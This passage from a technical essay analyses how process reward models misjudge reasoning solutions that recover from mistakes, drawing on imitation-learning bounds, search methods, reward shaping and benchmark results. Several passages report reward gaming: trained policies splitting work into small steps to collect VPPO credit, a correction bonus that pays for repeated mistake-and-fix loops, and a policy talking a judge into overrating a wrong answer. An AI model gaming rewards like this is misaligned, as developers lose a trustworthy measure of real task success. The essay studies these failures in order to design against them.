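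Labels estimated from completions can introduce the same mismatch. If the model that writes the completions recovers from a mistake at step 2 one time in ten, and the policy in use recovers four times in ten, the label's estimated chance of success from the same prefix is too low for that policy.

*Importance weighting*, the textbook correction for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each training example by U(x)/D(x), so that prefixes more common in use count for more. This recovers exactly the right average over covered prefixes, but it does not help with uncovered ones because they have no training examples to weight. The weighted loss therefore leaves out the whole 36%.

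A little coverage may be no better than none. PRM800K probably contains a few post-error prefixes because labellers missed the errors. If post-error prefixes made up 0.1% of the training prefixes and 36% of those in use, each one in the training set would need a weight of about 360. Reweighting would then magnify the worst labels in the set, the ones where labellers overlooked an error.

Laskey and colleagues found a related limit with robots. They bounded the extra error caused by the shift using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the robot's runs depart from the demonstrations. This divergence is infinite if the robot has any chance of reaching a state that the demonstrations exclude. Their method, DART, therefore adds noise to the supervisor's controls during the demonstrations, so that the supervisor has to show how to recover. When people trained a physical robot to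 grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than plain imitation.

The bound may also be far too pessimistic, because it ignores what a PRM learned before training on step labels. Taken literally, it counts nearly every long prefix as uncovered, since the same twenty lines of reasoning hardly ever occur twice. PRMs can still score new on-track solutions because they start from language models that already represent similar arguments in similar ways. Pretraining text presumably includes many examples of people noticing and correcting their mistakes, so a PRM may score step 4 reasonably well even if it has seen no labelled repairs.

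Judges that work from a prompt alone are the extreme case because they have no step-labelled training set. Under the bound, they could be wrong about everything, yet Gan and colleagues found one useful enough to label the steps around a repair. Only experiments can show whether training on first-error labels preserves or damages this ability, since the bound shows only how much of a judge's accuracy depends on it.

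### Long runs need not be fatal

The T² result suggests that imitation should fail badly on long tasks, yet language models learn largely by imitating text and can write long passages. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain part of this. *Behaviour cloning* is plain imitation from recorded runs, with no further questions to the expert. They analysed it with the log loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises an imitator according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

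J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

J is now a reward, so higher is better. R is the largest total reward in a run, |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could choose among, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length T does not appear directly, but if every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the gap grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than growing in proportion to T².

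The proof avoids the squared term by considering whole runs instead of separate steps. The expert and the imitator are in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. Training with log loss keeps that chance small, and a disagreement can lower the total reward by at most R. This result is compatible with the older bound, which starts from an error rate per step and has to allow for errors in the most damaging places.

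The conditions are fairly demanding. The class of policies must contain the expert, and its complexity must not grow with the length of the task, which usually means using the same parameters at every step. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap did not grow significantly with longer runs. It did grow with length in a task where a language model had to close open brackets in the right order, and Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert.

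When the model class does not contain the expert, the error can again depend on the sequence length T. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where some available model is within a squared distance ε² of the target, but training with the log loss picks one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, up to a fixed limit. Another estimator avoids this growth in principle, but it is computationally impractical. For any objective that sums a separate loss for each token, the squared distance grows by a factor of at least order T in the worst case.

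Even in its strongest form, the result of Foster and colleagues is reassuring mainly for policies. An imitator that rarely makes a first mistake rarely has to recover from one. Training a judge doesn't reduce the number of mistakes it sees in the same way, because the policy makes them. Training the judge for longer on on-track prefixes leaves p at 36%.

Foster and colleagues also describe a contrived two-step task in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but the second move is easy to learn and can correct a wrong first one. DAgger needs only a few runs to learn this task, while learning from recordings alone can take arbitrarily many.

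### Final answers can replace some missing step labels

Most of the solutions in PRM800K were written out in full, so they have final answers even where they lack step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much a learner loses if it sees only the total reward of each run. They fitted step rewards whose sum matched the recorded totals, and proved that the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order

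T^(3/2) × √(C′ log(|R|/δ)/n),

where |R| is now the number of candidate reward functions and n is the number of runs. C′ is the largest ratio between how often that policy and the data-collecting policy take a given action in a given state. Outcome labels are therefore no worse than step labels in statistical terms, up to factors that are polynomial in T.

This is surprising, because a large positive error on one step and a large negative error on another can still give an accurate total. The proof allows such errors but shows that they also nearly cancel in the new policy's runs, provided that policy mostly visits states that are common in the recorded runs. Recorded runs reach and leave each such state by different routes. If the summed error before or after the state varied a lot from run to run, some recorded totals would be wrong. Each sum must therefore stay nearly the same whichever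 route a run takes, so a policy that combines familiar states in new ways still gets a nearly correct total.

For recovery, this means labels on the later steps are not strictly necessary for finding a good policy. Complete runs with known outcomes contain mistakes, repairs and failed repairs, and a learner can in principle use them to tell which policies do well, even if some of the step rewards it fits are wrong. This guarantee does not extend to judging whether a particular step is right. Jia and colleagues also proved that using progress, the change in the chance of success that a step brings, as the training reward leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy, and this measure also ranks recovering runs low.

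But C′ is a coverage condition like the one in the bound for judges. If the recorded runs contain no repairs but the policy in use makes them, C′ is infinite. The condition is harder to meet for text, because the state is the whole prefix. As Jia and colleagues note, covering the states then means covering entire runs. If the policy in use is 1.2 times as likely as the data-collecting policy to take each step of a 20-step run, the ratio for the whole run is about 38.

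Their main theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded runs. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied policies that have to explore. They found an efficient method for many such problems, but also a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes alone takes a number of runs exponential in the dimension d of the reward function. With step rewards, a number of runs proportional to about d² is enough. So final answers are most likely to make up for missing step labels when the recorded runs include plenty of recoveries, and may be a poor substitute when the policy still has to discover how to recover.

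## What misjudged steps do to search and training

The harm from a wrong step score depends on whether a program uses the score to choose between finished runs, decide which prefix to extend, or reward the policy. Some of these uses penalise recovery even when every step score is accurate.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a judge gives the five steps of the pens run the scores 0.95, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. Under error propagation and cessation, these are good scores because they are low for the mistake and the step that builds on it, and high for the repair. A second run arrives at a wrong answer, but the judge can't find the fault and gives each of its five steps 0.7. Best-of-N reduces each list to one number, and which run it selects depends on the rule it uses to do this.

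| Rule | Recovered run | Wrong run | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.016 | 0.168 | Wrong run |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | Wrong run |
| Geometric mean | 0.44 | 0.70 | Wrong run |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.70 | Wrong run |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.70 | Recovered run |

Four of the five rules reject the right answer, although the judge scored every step of that run sensibly.

If errors on different steps are independent, the product is the probability that every step is right. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the correctness of a prefix this way. The pens run contains a wrong step, so a product near zero is accurate. But the purpose of best-of-N is to pick a run whose final answer is right, and a mistake that the policy has corrected no longer affects whether the answer is right.

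Multiplying chances of success is harder to defend. The invented chances for the pens run were 0.92, 0.40, 0.70, 0.97 and 1.00. Their product is 0.25, even though the run has certainly reached the right answer. The final value already reflects everything before it, so a program should use that value alone.

The last-step rule can also fail if the judge considers only the current step. Suppose the policy never rechecks and ends with "37 pens make 12 bags with one left over". The division is correct, so the judge could give this step 0.95. The rule is safe only when the last score reflects the state of the whole prefix.

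Chen and colleagues' model combines both kinds of score, ranking prefixes by g + βh, where g combines the step scores, h is the estimated chance of success and β is the weight on h. If g is the product, and h is 0.95 for the recovered run and 0.7 for the wrong one, the recovered run ranks higher when β exceeds about 0.61. Choosing among 512 solutions per problem, such a model picked a right answer for 63.4% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 58.4% for a plain PRM built on the same base model. These figures don't separate recovered solutions from the rest, so recoveries may account for little of the gain.

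The product of the step scores also falls with every extra step, so a repair lowers it even if all the added steps score well. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, and ten give 0.60. The geometric mean removes this effect of length. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) applied both rules to the same step scores for pools of 32 solutions. When Zheng deleted one step from a solution and rescored it, the selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scoring model and benchmark, by 9.6 percentage points on average.

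On the unedited pools, the two rules chose different solutions for 216 of 500 MATH problems when a Qwen PRM scored the steps. Their accuracy was still almost the same, with 372 correct for the product and 369 for the geometric mean, so the choice of rule may not matter much for ordinary problems. We can learn little about recovery from this comparison, though, because both rules reject the recovered run in the table.

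### Pruning before the repair

Beam search chooses earlier and with less information. After step 2 of the pens run, the program compares the prefix with competing prefixes and drops those with low scores. If it drops this one, the policy never writes steps 3 to 5, so even a judge that would have scored step 4 perfectly never scores it.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes discarding early errors as one of the purposes of search. This is usually sensible, since a search has little reason to keep a prefix with a 0.4 chance of success when the beam also holds an on-track one with a 0.9 chance. But it can hurt when the rivals are worse than they look. Suppose a judge trained on monotone labels gives the pens prefix 0.1 after step 2 and gives 0.3 to a rival that has chosen a poor method. If their real chances are 0.4 and 0.2, the search keeps the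 prefix that is half as likely to succeed.

Search is especially likely to prune a run that takes several steps to repair a mistake. The pens run scores low after step 2 and again after step 3, so it has to survive two rounds of pruning. If a low-scoring prefix has an independent 30% chance of surviving each round, it survives both 9% of the time. With five low-scoring steps before the correction, it survives about 0.2% of the time.

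Keeping more prefixes helps, but only up to a point. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses how choosing the highest score turns a judge's errors into a bias, because the highest-scoring prefix is often the one the judge overrated most. A single overrated rival can displace a good prefix when the search keeps only one, but it takes w overrated rivals when the search keeps w.

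Suppose a recovering prefix competes with eight hopeless rivals, each with a 10% chance of outscoring it. A search that keeps one prefix loses the recovering one 57% of the time. Keeping two reduces that to 19%, and keeping four reduces it to 0.5%. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. A judge that marks down every prefix containing an error puts the recovering one at a disadvantage against all its on-track rivals at once. If each rival's chance of outscoring it rises to 50%, a search that keeps four prefixes still loses it 64% of the time.

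### Search that can go back

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) designed a search that can delete steps as well as add them. When the reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the search is meant to produce right solutions in the same proportions as the policy would. If the policy reaches the right answer by one route twice as often as by another, the search should too.

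The simpler method only moves forward, picking each step with probability proportional to the policy's own probability for that step times the estimated chance of success afterwards. This works perfectly with exact estimates, but small errors build up. In one of the paper's examples, a sequence may contain the letters a and b but not c, and the judge overrates every prefix that ends in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the search picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 10,000 letters, that gives about 238 more a's than expected, a difference of nearly five standard deviations.

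In their other example, which is closer to recovery, the judge's scores arrive one step late, so the score after each step describes the prefix before that step. In the pens run, the score would first reflect the 37 at step 3, too late for a search that has already accepted step 2 and can't return to it.

The method with backtracking, called VGB, works like this:

1. Start with an empty solution.
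2. With probability one half, stay at the current prefix. This makes the process settle down in the long run.
3. Otherwise, give each possible next step a weight equal to the policy's probability for it times the estimated chance of success afterwards.
4. Give the option of deleting the last step a weight equal to the estimated chance of success at the current prefix.
5. Choose among these moves in proportion to their weights, then return to step 2 of this list. Stop after a set number of moves, and start again if the solution is unfinished.

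With exact estimates, the forward weights add up to the current chance of success, so the search is as likely to go back as forward. Suppose the judge misses the mistake in the pens run and scores the prefix 0.8 after step 2, but the scores of possible next steps average 0.2 because those steps expose the problem. The weights are then 0.8 for going back and 0.2 for going forward, so the search deletes the mistake four times in five.

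Wrong estimates at unfinished prefixes affect how long the search takes, but not the final proportions of finished solutions. Let π(x) be the probability that the policy writes prefix x, and V(x) the judge's estimate at x. In the long run, the search moves between x and the prefix one step shorter equally often in each direction, at a rate proportional to π(x)V(x). A finished solution connects only to the prefix one step shorter, so the search visits it in proportion to its own π(x)V(x), where V(x) is the true final reward. The method assumes this reward is available.

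The main guarantee for the search assumes that the estimated chance of success is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true chance at every unfinished prefix. For solutions of H steps, the search then needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. It may stop at an unfinished solution and have to restart about H times, bringing the total to roughly H³ moves. Sampling whole solutions until one is right can take exponentially many attempts.

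"Every unfinished prefix" includes those just after a mistake. If a judge gives 0.04 to a prefix whose real chance of success is 0.40, then 1 + ε is at least 10, and the bound on the number of moves is 10,000 times larger than for an exact judge. A score of exactly zero is worse, because the search never enters that prefix and can't produce any solution that passes through it. Monotone labels train a judge towards such scores.

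Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that averages the estimation errors over correct solutions. If one correct solution in five passes through a prefix whose score is ten times too low, and the other scores are accurate, the error factor is 2.8 instead of 10. But this guarantee ensures only that the search gives most correct solutions a reasonable probability, and the number of moves grows with H⁵.

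Going back also makes judging easier. Once the search deletes step 2, the prefix is on track again, and the judge doesn't have to determine whether 37 or 39 now applies. But this works only when a program can undo the step, which rules out steps such as sending an email.

The experiments tested the method mainly on small, controlled tasks. In one, a language model that had learned to write balanced brackets, mostly square ones, had to continue from 16 round brackets. This is a little like continuing after an error, since the model completes such unusual beginnings much less accurately. Forward-only methods with up to 32 candidates per block could not beat VGB on both accuracy and the variety of correct answers. When a small Qwen model wrote tests for Python functions, VGB reproduced the intended range of test lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, but did about equally well on two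 other measures. The improvements mostly required more computation. None of these tasks involved mathematical solutions containing mistakes, so the evidence that VGB can remedy misjudged recovery is still mainly theoretical.

### Rewards for correcting mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a misjudged step can change the policy itself. Suppose each step gets a reward of 1 if it is labeled right and 0 if it is labeled wrong. Under monotone labels, the pens run receives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. A run that makes the same mistake and immediately answers "12 bags with one left over" receives 1, 0, 0. Both total 1, so the pens run gets no reward for its correction.

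Recovering from a mistake can even lower a run's total reward. Many training methods subtract an average from the rewards, so that below-average steps become less likely. If the average is 0.5, the recovered run totals −1.5 and the shorter wrong run −0.5. The policy therefore gets more reward by stopping at a wrong answer than by recovering, unless the right final answer adds more than 1 to the total.

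In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) saw a related collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, after subtracting an average. The model's answers became shorter and eventually turned into meaningless strings. They attribute the collapse to low scores early in an answer outweighing a high score later. They conclude that even perfectly estimated step rewards are unsafe to use alone in this kind of training.

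Another method tested, PURE, values a run by its lowest step score. The recovered run's value is therefore 0.1 however well steps 4 and 5 score, so again the repair adds no reward. PURE still did well on ordinary problems. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 64.2% on MATH, compared with 61.2% with final-answer rewards alone. A poor incentive for recovery doesn't necessarily lower a policy's overall accuracy, at least on problems of this length.

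A bonus for corrections, the obvious fix, can give a policy a net reward for making mistakes and correcting them. If a mistake lowers the reward by 0.5 and its correction raises it by 1, each pair adds 0.5. A policy could write 48 − 9 = 37 and correct it ten times, gaining 5, and then also receive the reward for giving the right answer.

Something similar happened when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

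### Rewards that cancel over a cycle

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add step rewards without creating such loops. It starts from a *potential*, Φ(s), which is any number assigned to each state s. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, the rewards along a run add up to

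(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

The terms between Φ₀ and Φ_T cancel. If a run leaves a state and later returns to it, Φ_T equals Φ₀, so the rewards over the loop sum to zero.

If the potential is the chance of success, F is the progress measure from the first table. The pens run earns +0.02, −0.52, +0.30, +0.27 and +0.03, for a total of 0.10. A run that went from 0.90 to 1.00 without a mistake would also earn 0.10. The mistake gets a large penalty and the repair gets a matching reward, so the policy gets useful feedback on both but can't raise its total by making a mistake and then repairing it.

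The proof takes one line of algebra. Let Q(s, a) be the largest expected total reward after action a in state s. The extra rewards change it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some problem.

The theorem does not require the potential to be accurate. Suppose a judge that tends not to raise a score after lowering it gives the pens run 0.92 after step 1 and 0.05 from then on. The mistake earns −0.87 and the repair earns nothing. The best policy stays the same, because the reward for a right final answer still favours the repair, but learning is slower. Klassen points out that a potential equal to the best achievable value would make learning easy, which is a reason to want good estimates after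 mistakes.

The theorem is stricter about how a developer uses the potential:

- The potential must be zero once the run is over. Otherwise a policy that talks the judge into scoring a wrong final answer at 0.9 keeps that credit. With zero at the end and γ = 1, every run from the same starting point earns the same total in extra rewards.
- Penalties must stay in. If a developer replaces negative changes with zero, the mistake in the pens run costs nothing and its repair earns 0.57, so the loop pays again.
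- Training must count later rewards when it credits a step. If it looks only at the immediate change, a step can gain from an inflated score that a later step will give back.

In text, a repaired run never quite returns to its earlier state, because the 37 is still there. The terms in the sum still cancel, so a judge that overrates phrases like "let me recheck" can't raise the total for a complete run. But the theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. A policy still has little to learn from when successful repairs are very rare in its training runs.

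### Using only the first error

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest avoiding most of these problems by ignoring the judge's scores after the first mistake. They argue that step scores are biased and hard to interpret as rewards, while the first error has a clear correct location, so benchmarks can test whether a judge finds it.

The VPPO method gives a credit of 1 to every part of a solution with a right answer. In a solution with a wrong answer, it uses a PRM to find the first step that scores below 0.8. The part before that step, the "good prefix", gets a credit of 0.5 and the rest gets zero. VPPO then subtracts the average credit of all solutions to the same problem.

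Suppose one solution is right and another is wrong, and the good prefix makes up 40% of the wrong one. Their average credits are 1 and 0.2, so the overall average is 0.6. The right solution gets +0.4 throughout, the good prefix gets −0.1, and everything after it gets −0.6. In a variant for stronger models, the −0.1 becomes zero. If both solutions were wrong, with the same 40% split, the good prefixes would get +0.3 and the rest −0.2. Final-answer rewards would give the policy no training signal in that case, because both solutions would score the same.

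Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. The steps before the first error, or the good prefix, made up 34% of the solution on average. They also sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. For eight problems, all 32 solutions failed, but the policy reached a right answer when it continued from at least one of the good prefixes. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the policy had 32 new attempts from every good prefix, up to about a thousand per problem.

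The training results are more convincing. The table gives average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks. GRPO is a standard method that here rewards only final answers. The third column gives the results when the average PRM score is added to that reward.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with average PRM score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
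| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Adding all the step scores made each model worse than using no judge, while using only the first error made each one better. This is good evidence that developers should not simply add up a current PRM's scores, but it doesn't show that accurate scores for later steps would be useless.

Policies learned to exploit the method by splitting their work into many small steps, which moved more text into the part before the first error. Liu and colleagues countered this by withholding credit from the end of that part, over a stretch as long as the problem statement.

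VPPO does reward some recoveries. The pens run ends with the right answer, so all its steps get full credit, including the recheck and, less helpfully, the mistake. The method loses information when a run recovers and then fails for another reason. If the policy corrected 37 to 39 but then wrote 39 ÷ 3 = 12, the recheck would get the same penalty as the two mistakes.

This matters more in long runs. In the earlier example, where each step had a 5% chance of being the first mistake, 80% of the steps in a 100-step run came after that mistake on average. VPPO would treat all of those steps alike whenever the run failed. Agents often recover from a mistake and still fail the task, as the runs in *How GUI Agents Fail* showed, so VPPO could discard most of the evidence about which repairs work.

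### Labels that go out of date

A judge that scores post-error prefixes accurately at first may become inaccurate as training changes how well the policy recovers. Labels for the chance of success go out of date because they depend on the policy, though labels for correctness stay valid.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, directly measured how reinforcement learning changes an agent's recovery from failed tool calls. They collected 191 prefixes that contained a failed call, about half from an agent trained by reinforcement learning and half from its base model. Each model took one action from every prefix. The trained agent corrected the call in 41.4% of cases and the base model in 27.2%. Since both models started from the same prefixes, the trained agent can't have done better by making easier mistakes.

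Zhu and colleagues also let both models continue from planted errors to the end of the task, which tests full recovery and not just whether a model corrects a call. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time and the base model 38.6%. In a programming task, they succeeded 38.5% and 22.9% of the time. A judge calibrated to the base model would therefore underestimate the trained model's success rate from these prefixes by about 13 and 16 points. The planted errors were artificial, such as a random move away from the goal, so the gap might differ for mistakes the agents make themselves.

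The improvement came mostly after errors. After a planted error, the trained model chose the better next action in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of programming states, compared with 42.8% and 46.8% across states in general. Old labels may therefore remain fairly accurate on prefixes that are still on track but become too pessimistic after a mistake.

The right score also depends on how many actions remain. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues gave each model eight attempts per task. With the full 70 actions, the trained model solved 72.4% of tasks in at least one attempt and the base model 61.6%. With a quarter of that limit, the trained model solved 28.7% and the base model 30.3%. Recovery takes actions, so a prefix that deserves a high score early in a run may deserve a low one near the limit.

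Out-of-date labels do the most damage when a search uses them to prune. Suppose a search scores a FrozenLake prefix at 0.39, the base model's success rate, and drops it for another whose true chance of success is 0.45. With the trained policy, the dropped prefix would have had a 0.51 chance. With potential-based rewards, the same error slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. Developers can retrain the judge as the policy improves, but the new labels have to include the current policy's recoveries.

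## Evidence from mathematical reasoning

In the most direct test of whether PRMs misjudge recovery, Yang and colleagues compared how well three PRMs evaluated solutions that never went wrong and solutions that went wrong and recovered. All three did worse on the recovered solutions, two of them much worse, though the reason is less clear.

### Recovered and error-free solutions

Both test sets contain only solutions with the right final answer. Every step is right in the error-free set, while solutions in the other set contain mistakes that the policy later corrected. The table gives the share of solutions that each PRM accepted as correct. The last column is calculated from those shares, where the odds are the share accepted divided by the share rejected.

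| PRM | Error-free | Recovered | Odds of acceptance fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 9 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 79% | 27% | 10 |

Every solution in both sets is correct, so a judge that accepted everything would score 100% on each. The test measures only how often a PRM wrongly rejects a solution, so the Qwen PRM's small fall in score doesn't show that it can detect recovery. The odds of acceptance fell by a similar factor for all three PRMs, so the difference between a 10-point fall and a 52-point fall may mostly reflect how readily each PRM accepts solutions in general.

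The interpretation of the falls depends on how Yang and colleagues turned the step scores into a verdict on the whole solution, which they do not explain. If every step had to pass, a PRM that correctly marked step 2 of the pens run as wrong would reject the run, and the test would count that as a failure. If only the last step counted, a rejection would mean that the PRM had misjudged the repaired state.

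The last-step rule seems more likely. Yang and colleagues use it for best-of-N, and in a separate test the Skywork PRM accepted only 35% of correct steps. If every step had to pass, the PRM would be very unlikely to accept 93% of the error-free solutions, unless the two tests used different cut-offs or very different solutions.

The paper also doesn't give the size of the two sets or report matching them for length or difficulty. Recovered solutions are probably longer, since a mistake and its repair both take up steps, and harder problems probably produce more mistakes. But length alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If every step had to pass, and each had the same independent chance of passing, the recovered solutions would need to be 5.6 to 7.3 times as long as the error-free ones to produce these figures. Average solution length in the study differs by a factor of only 3.7 between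 the easiest and hardest problem sets.

The test is good evidence that some PRMs reject many recovered solutions, but weaker evidence that missing training data is the cause. Yang and colleagues then trained a new PRM to fix the problem but did not report its results on these two sets.

### Labels that allow for recovery

To fix this, they gave a reasoning model the problem, the solution and the reference answer, and had it label every step under the rules of error propagation and error cessation.

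One labelled solution compares the speeds of five runners. Step 5 miscalculates 4 ÷ 2.5 as 0.625, and steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using that number. Step 8 rechecks the calculation but repeats the mistake, and step 9 corrects the value to 1.6. Steps 1 to 4 are labelled "right", steps 5 to 8 "wrong", and steps 9 to 11 "right". Labels that stopped at the first mistake would have omitted the last six steps, including both the recheck that failed and the one that worked.

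Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples labelled this way. They tested it on the steps of 800 solutions to problems from MATH and AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. The table compares it with five other PRMs. Recall is the share of right steps that a PRM accepts, precision is the share of accepted steps that are right, and F1 combines the two. The last column gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems when the PRM picks one of 64 solutions.

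| PRM | Recall | Precision | F1 | Wrong steps accepted (estimate) | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 96% | 64% | 0.758 | 81% | 71.2% |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 99% | 61% | 0.758 | 94% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97% | 63% | 0.768 | 84% | 77.6% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 38% | 86% | 0.523 | 9% | 77.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 35% | 94% | 0.512 | 4% | 75.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 81% | 85% | 0.828 | 21% | 81.6% |

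The estimates for wrong steps assume that 60% of the test steps are right. The true share isn't given, but precision and recall set an upper limit on it. A PRM with recall r and precision p accepts rb/p of all steps, where b is the share that are right. This fraction cannot exceed 1, so b is at most p/r. For the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data, that limit is 0.613/0.994, or about 62%. If the true share is below 60%, all six estimates shrink by the same factor.

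The same limit gives a baseline for F1. A judge that accepted every step would have a recall of 1 and a precision of b, so its F1 would be 2b/(1 + b), or at most about 0.76. The first three PRMs in the table score almost exactly that, and their F1 looks respectable only because most steps are right. The new PRM improves on this baseline, with an F1 of 0.828, because it rejects far more wrong steps while still accepting most of the right ones.

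Part of that improvement may come from the choice of test labels. The test labels follow the same two rules as the new PRM's training data, whereas the other PRMs were trained on labels made in other ways. A PRM that accepts a true statement that depends on an earlier mistake, like step 3 of the pens run, loses marks for following a different convention. The test labels came from OpenAI's o1 model and human checkers, who read o1's explanation for each label before deciding whether they agreed. Reading the explanation first may have made them more likely to agree.

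### Does the gain come from the later steps?

The best-of-64 results are harder to connect to recovery. Math-Shepherd-7B was the best of the five older PRMs at choosing solutions, even though it had rejected 73% of the recovered solutions in the first test. A PRM can score recovered solutions far too low and still choose well, as long as it scores wrong solutions even lower or the policy also produces right solutions without mistakes.

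The new PRM chose a correct answer for 19 more of the 500 MATH problems than Math-Shepherd-7B did. On AIME, both chose a correct answer for 8 of the 30 problems. A harder AIME test used solutions from a different policy, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Each problem had ten candidate solutions, of which at most two were correct. The new PRM picked a correct one for 53% of the problems, and the best older PRM did so for 37%. The difference is only five problems, but it suggests that the gain isn't limited to the policy that produced the training data.

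Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the value of labels after the first mistake from the value of having more labels. They trained one PRM on all the steps, a second on the same solutions cut off at the first mistake, and a third on enough cut-off solutions to match the first PRM's number of labels. The table shows how often each PRM picked a right answer.

| Training labels | MATH, best of 8 | MATH, best of 64 | AIME, best of 64 |
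|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 78.6% | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Up to the first mistake | 76.4% | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first mistake, with extra solutions | 77.0% | 79.2% | 16.7% |

With the same number of labels, labeling steps only through the first mistake worked as well on MATH as labeling every step when choosing among 64 solutions, and slightly better when choosing among 16 or 32. On AIME, labeling every step was ahead by only one or two problems. This counts against the idea that older PRMs choose badly mainly because they lack labels after a mistake. Training on long solutions from a similar policy may matter more.

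However, Yang and colleagues did not report how the three PRMs compare on individual steps after a mistake, which would be a better test of recovery.

A third labelling rule makes the best-of-N results still harder to interpret. The labelling model marked the final step as right if its answer matched the reference answer and wrong otherwise, so the new PRM was trained directly to predict whether the final answer is right, much like an ORM. Best-of-N in this study uses only the score of the final step, so some of the new PRM's advantage in choosing solutions may come from that training.

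The advantage over the older PRMs grows where solutions contain more reflection. It was 0.4 percentage points on grade-school problems, 6.0 on MATH, 7.1 on a set of olympiad problems and 8.0 on AIME, while the average number of words such as "reconsider" rose from 2.5 to 12 per solution. We would expect this pattern if recovery were the cause. But difficulty and length rise along with reflection, and with only four problem sets we can't separate the effects of the three.

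Labels from completions did worse in a more controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues labelled about a million steps with eight completions each, which took about 23,000 A100 GPU-hours, and trained another PRM on the resulting hard labels. When choosing among 64 MATH solutions, it reached 76.0%, compared with 78.6% for a PRM trained on the same solutions under the new rules. The gap was wider with solutions from a Llama policy, at 43.6% against 51.8%.

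Step labels based on completions depend on the completer. On 1,000 solutions, two completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions. When they disagree about whether a step is right, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half of 21%, or 10.5%, before counting the steps that both got wrong.

### Lenient and strict judges

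Some PRMs in these tests accept almost every step, while others reject most of the correct ones. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the same split using 2,995 solutions in which GPT-4o had inserted mistakes. The last three judges in the table are general-purpose models given a prompt.

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% |
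| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 62.8% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 69.0% |

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) attributes leniency to unbalanced training data, since 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K are positive. The paper reports that on PRMBench, another benchmark with planted errors, the Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B was an exception, accepting only 52.3% of correct steps and rejecting 73.9% of wrong ones.

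Training labels alone can't explain the direction of the bias. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the PRM they trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 99% of correct steps, while Math-Shepherd-7B, the original PRM built with the same labelling method, accepted 38%. Differences in the base model, the training or the cut-off score must also matter.

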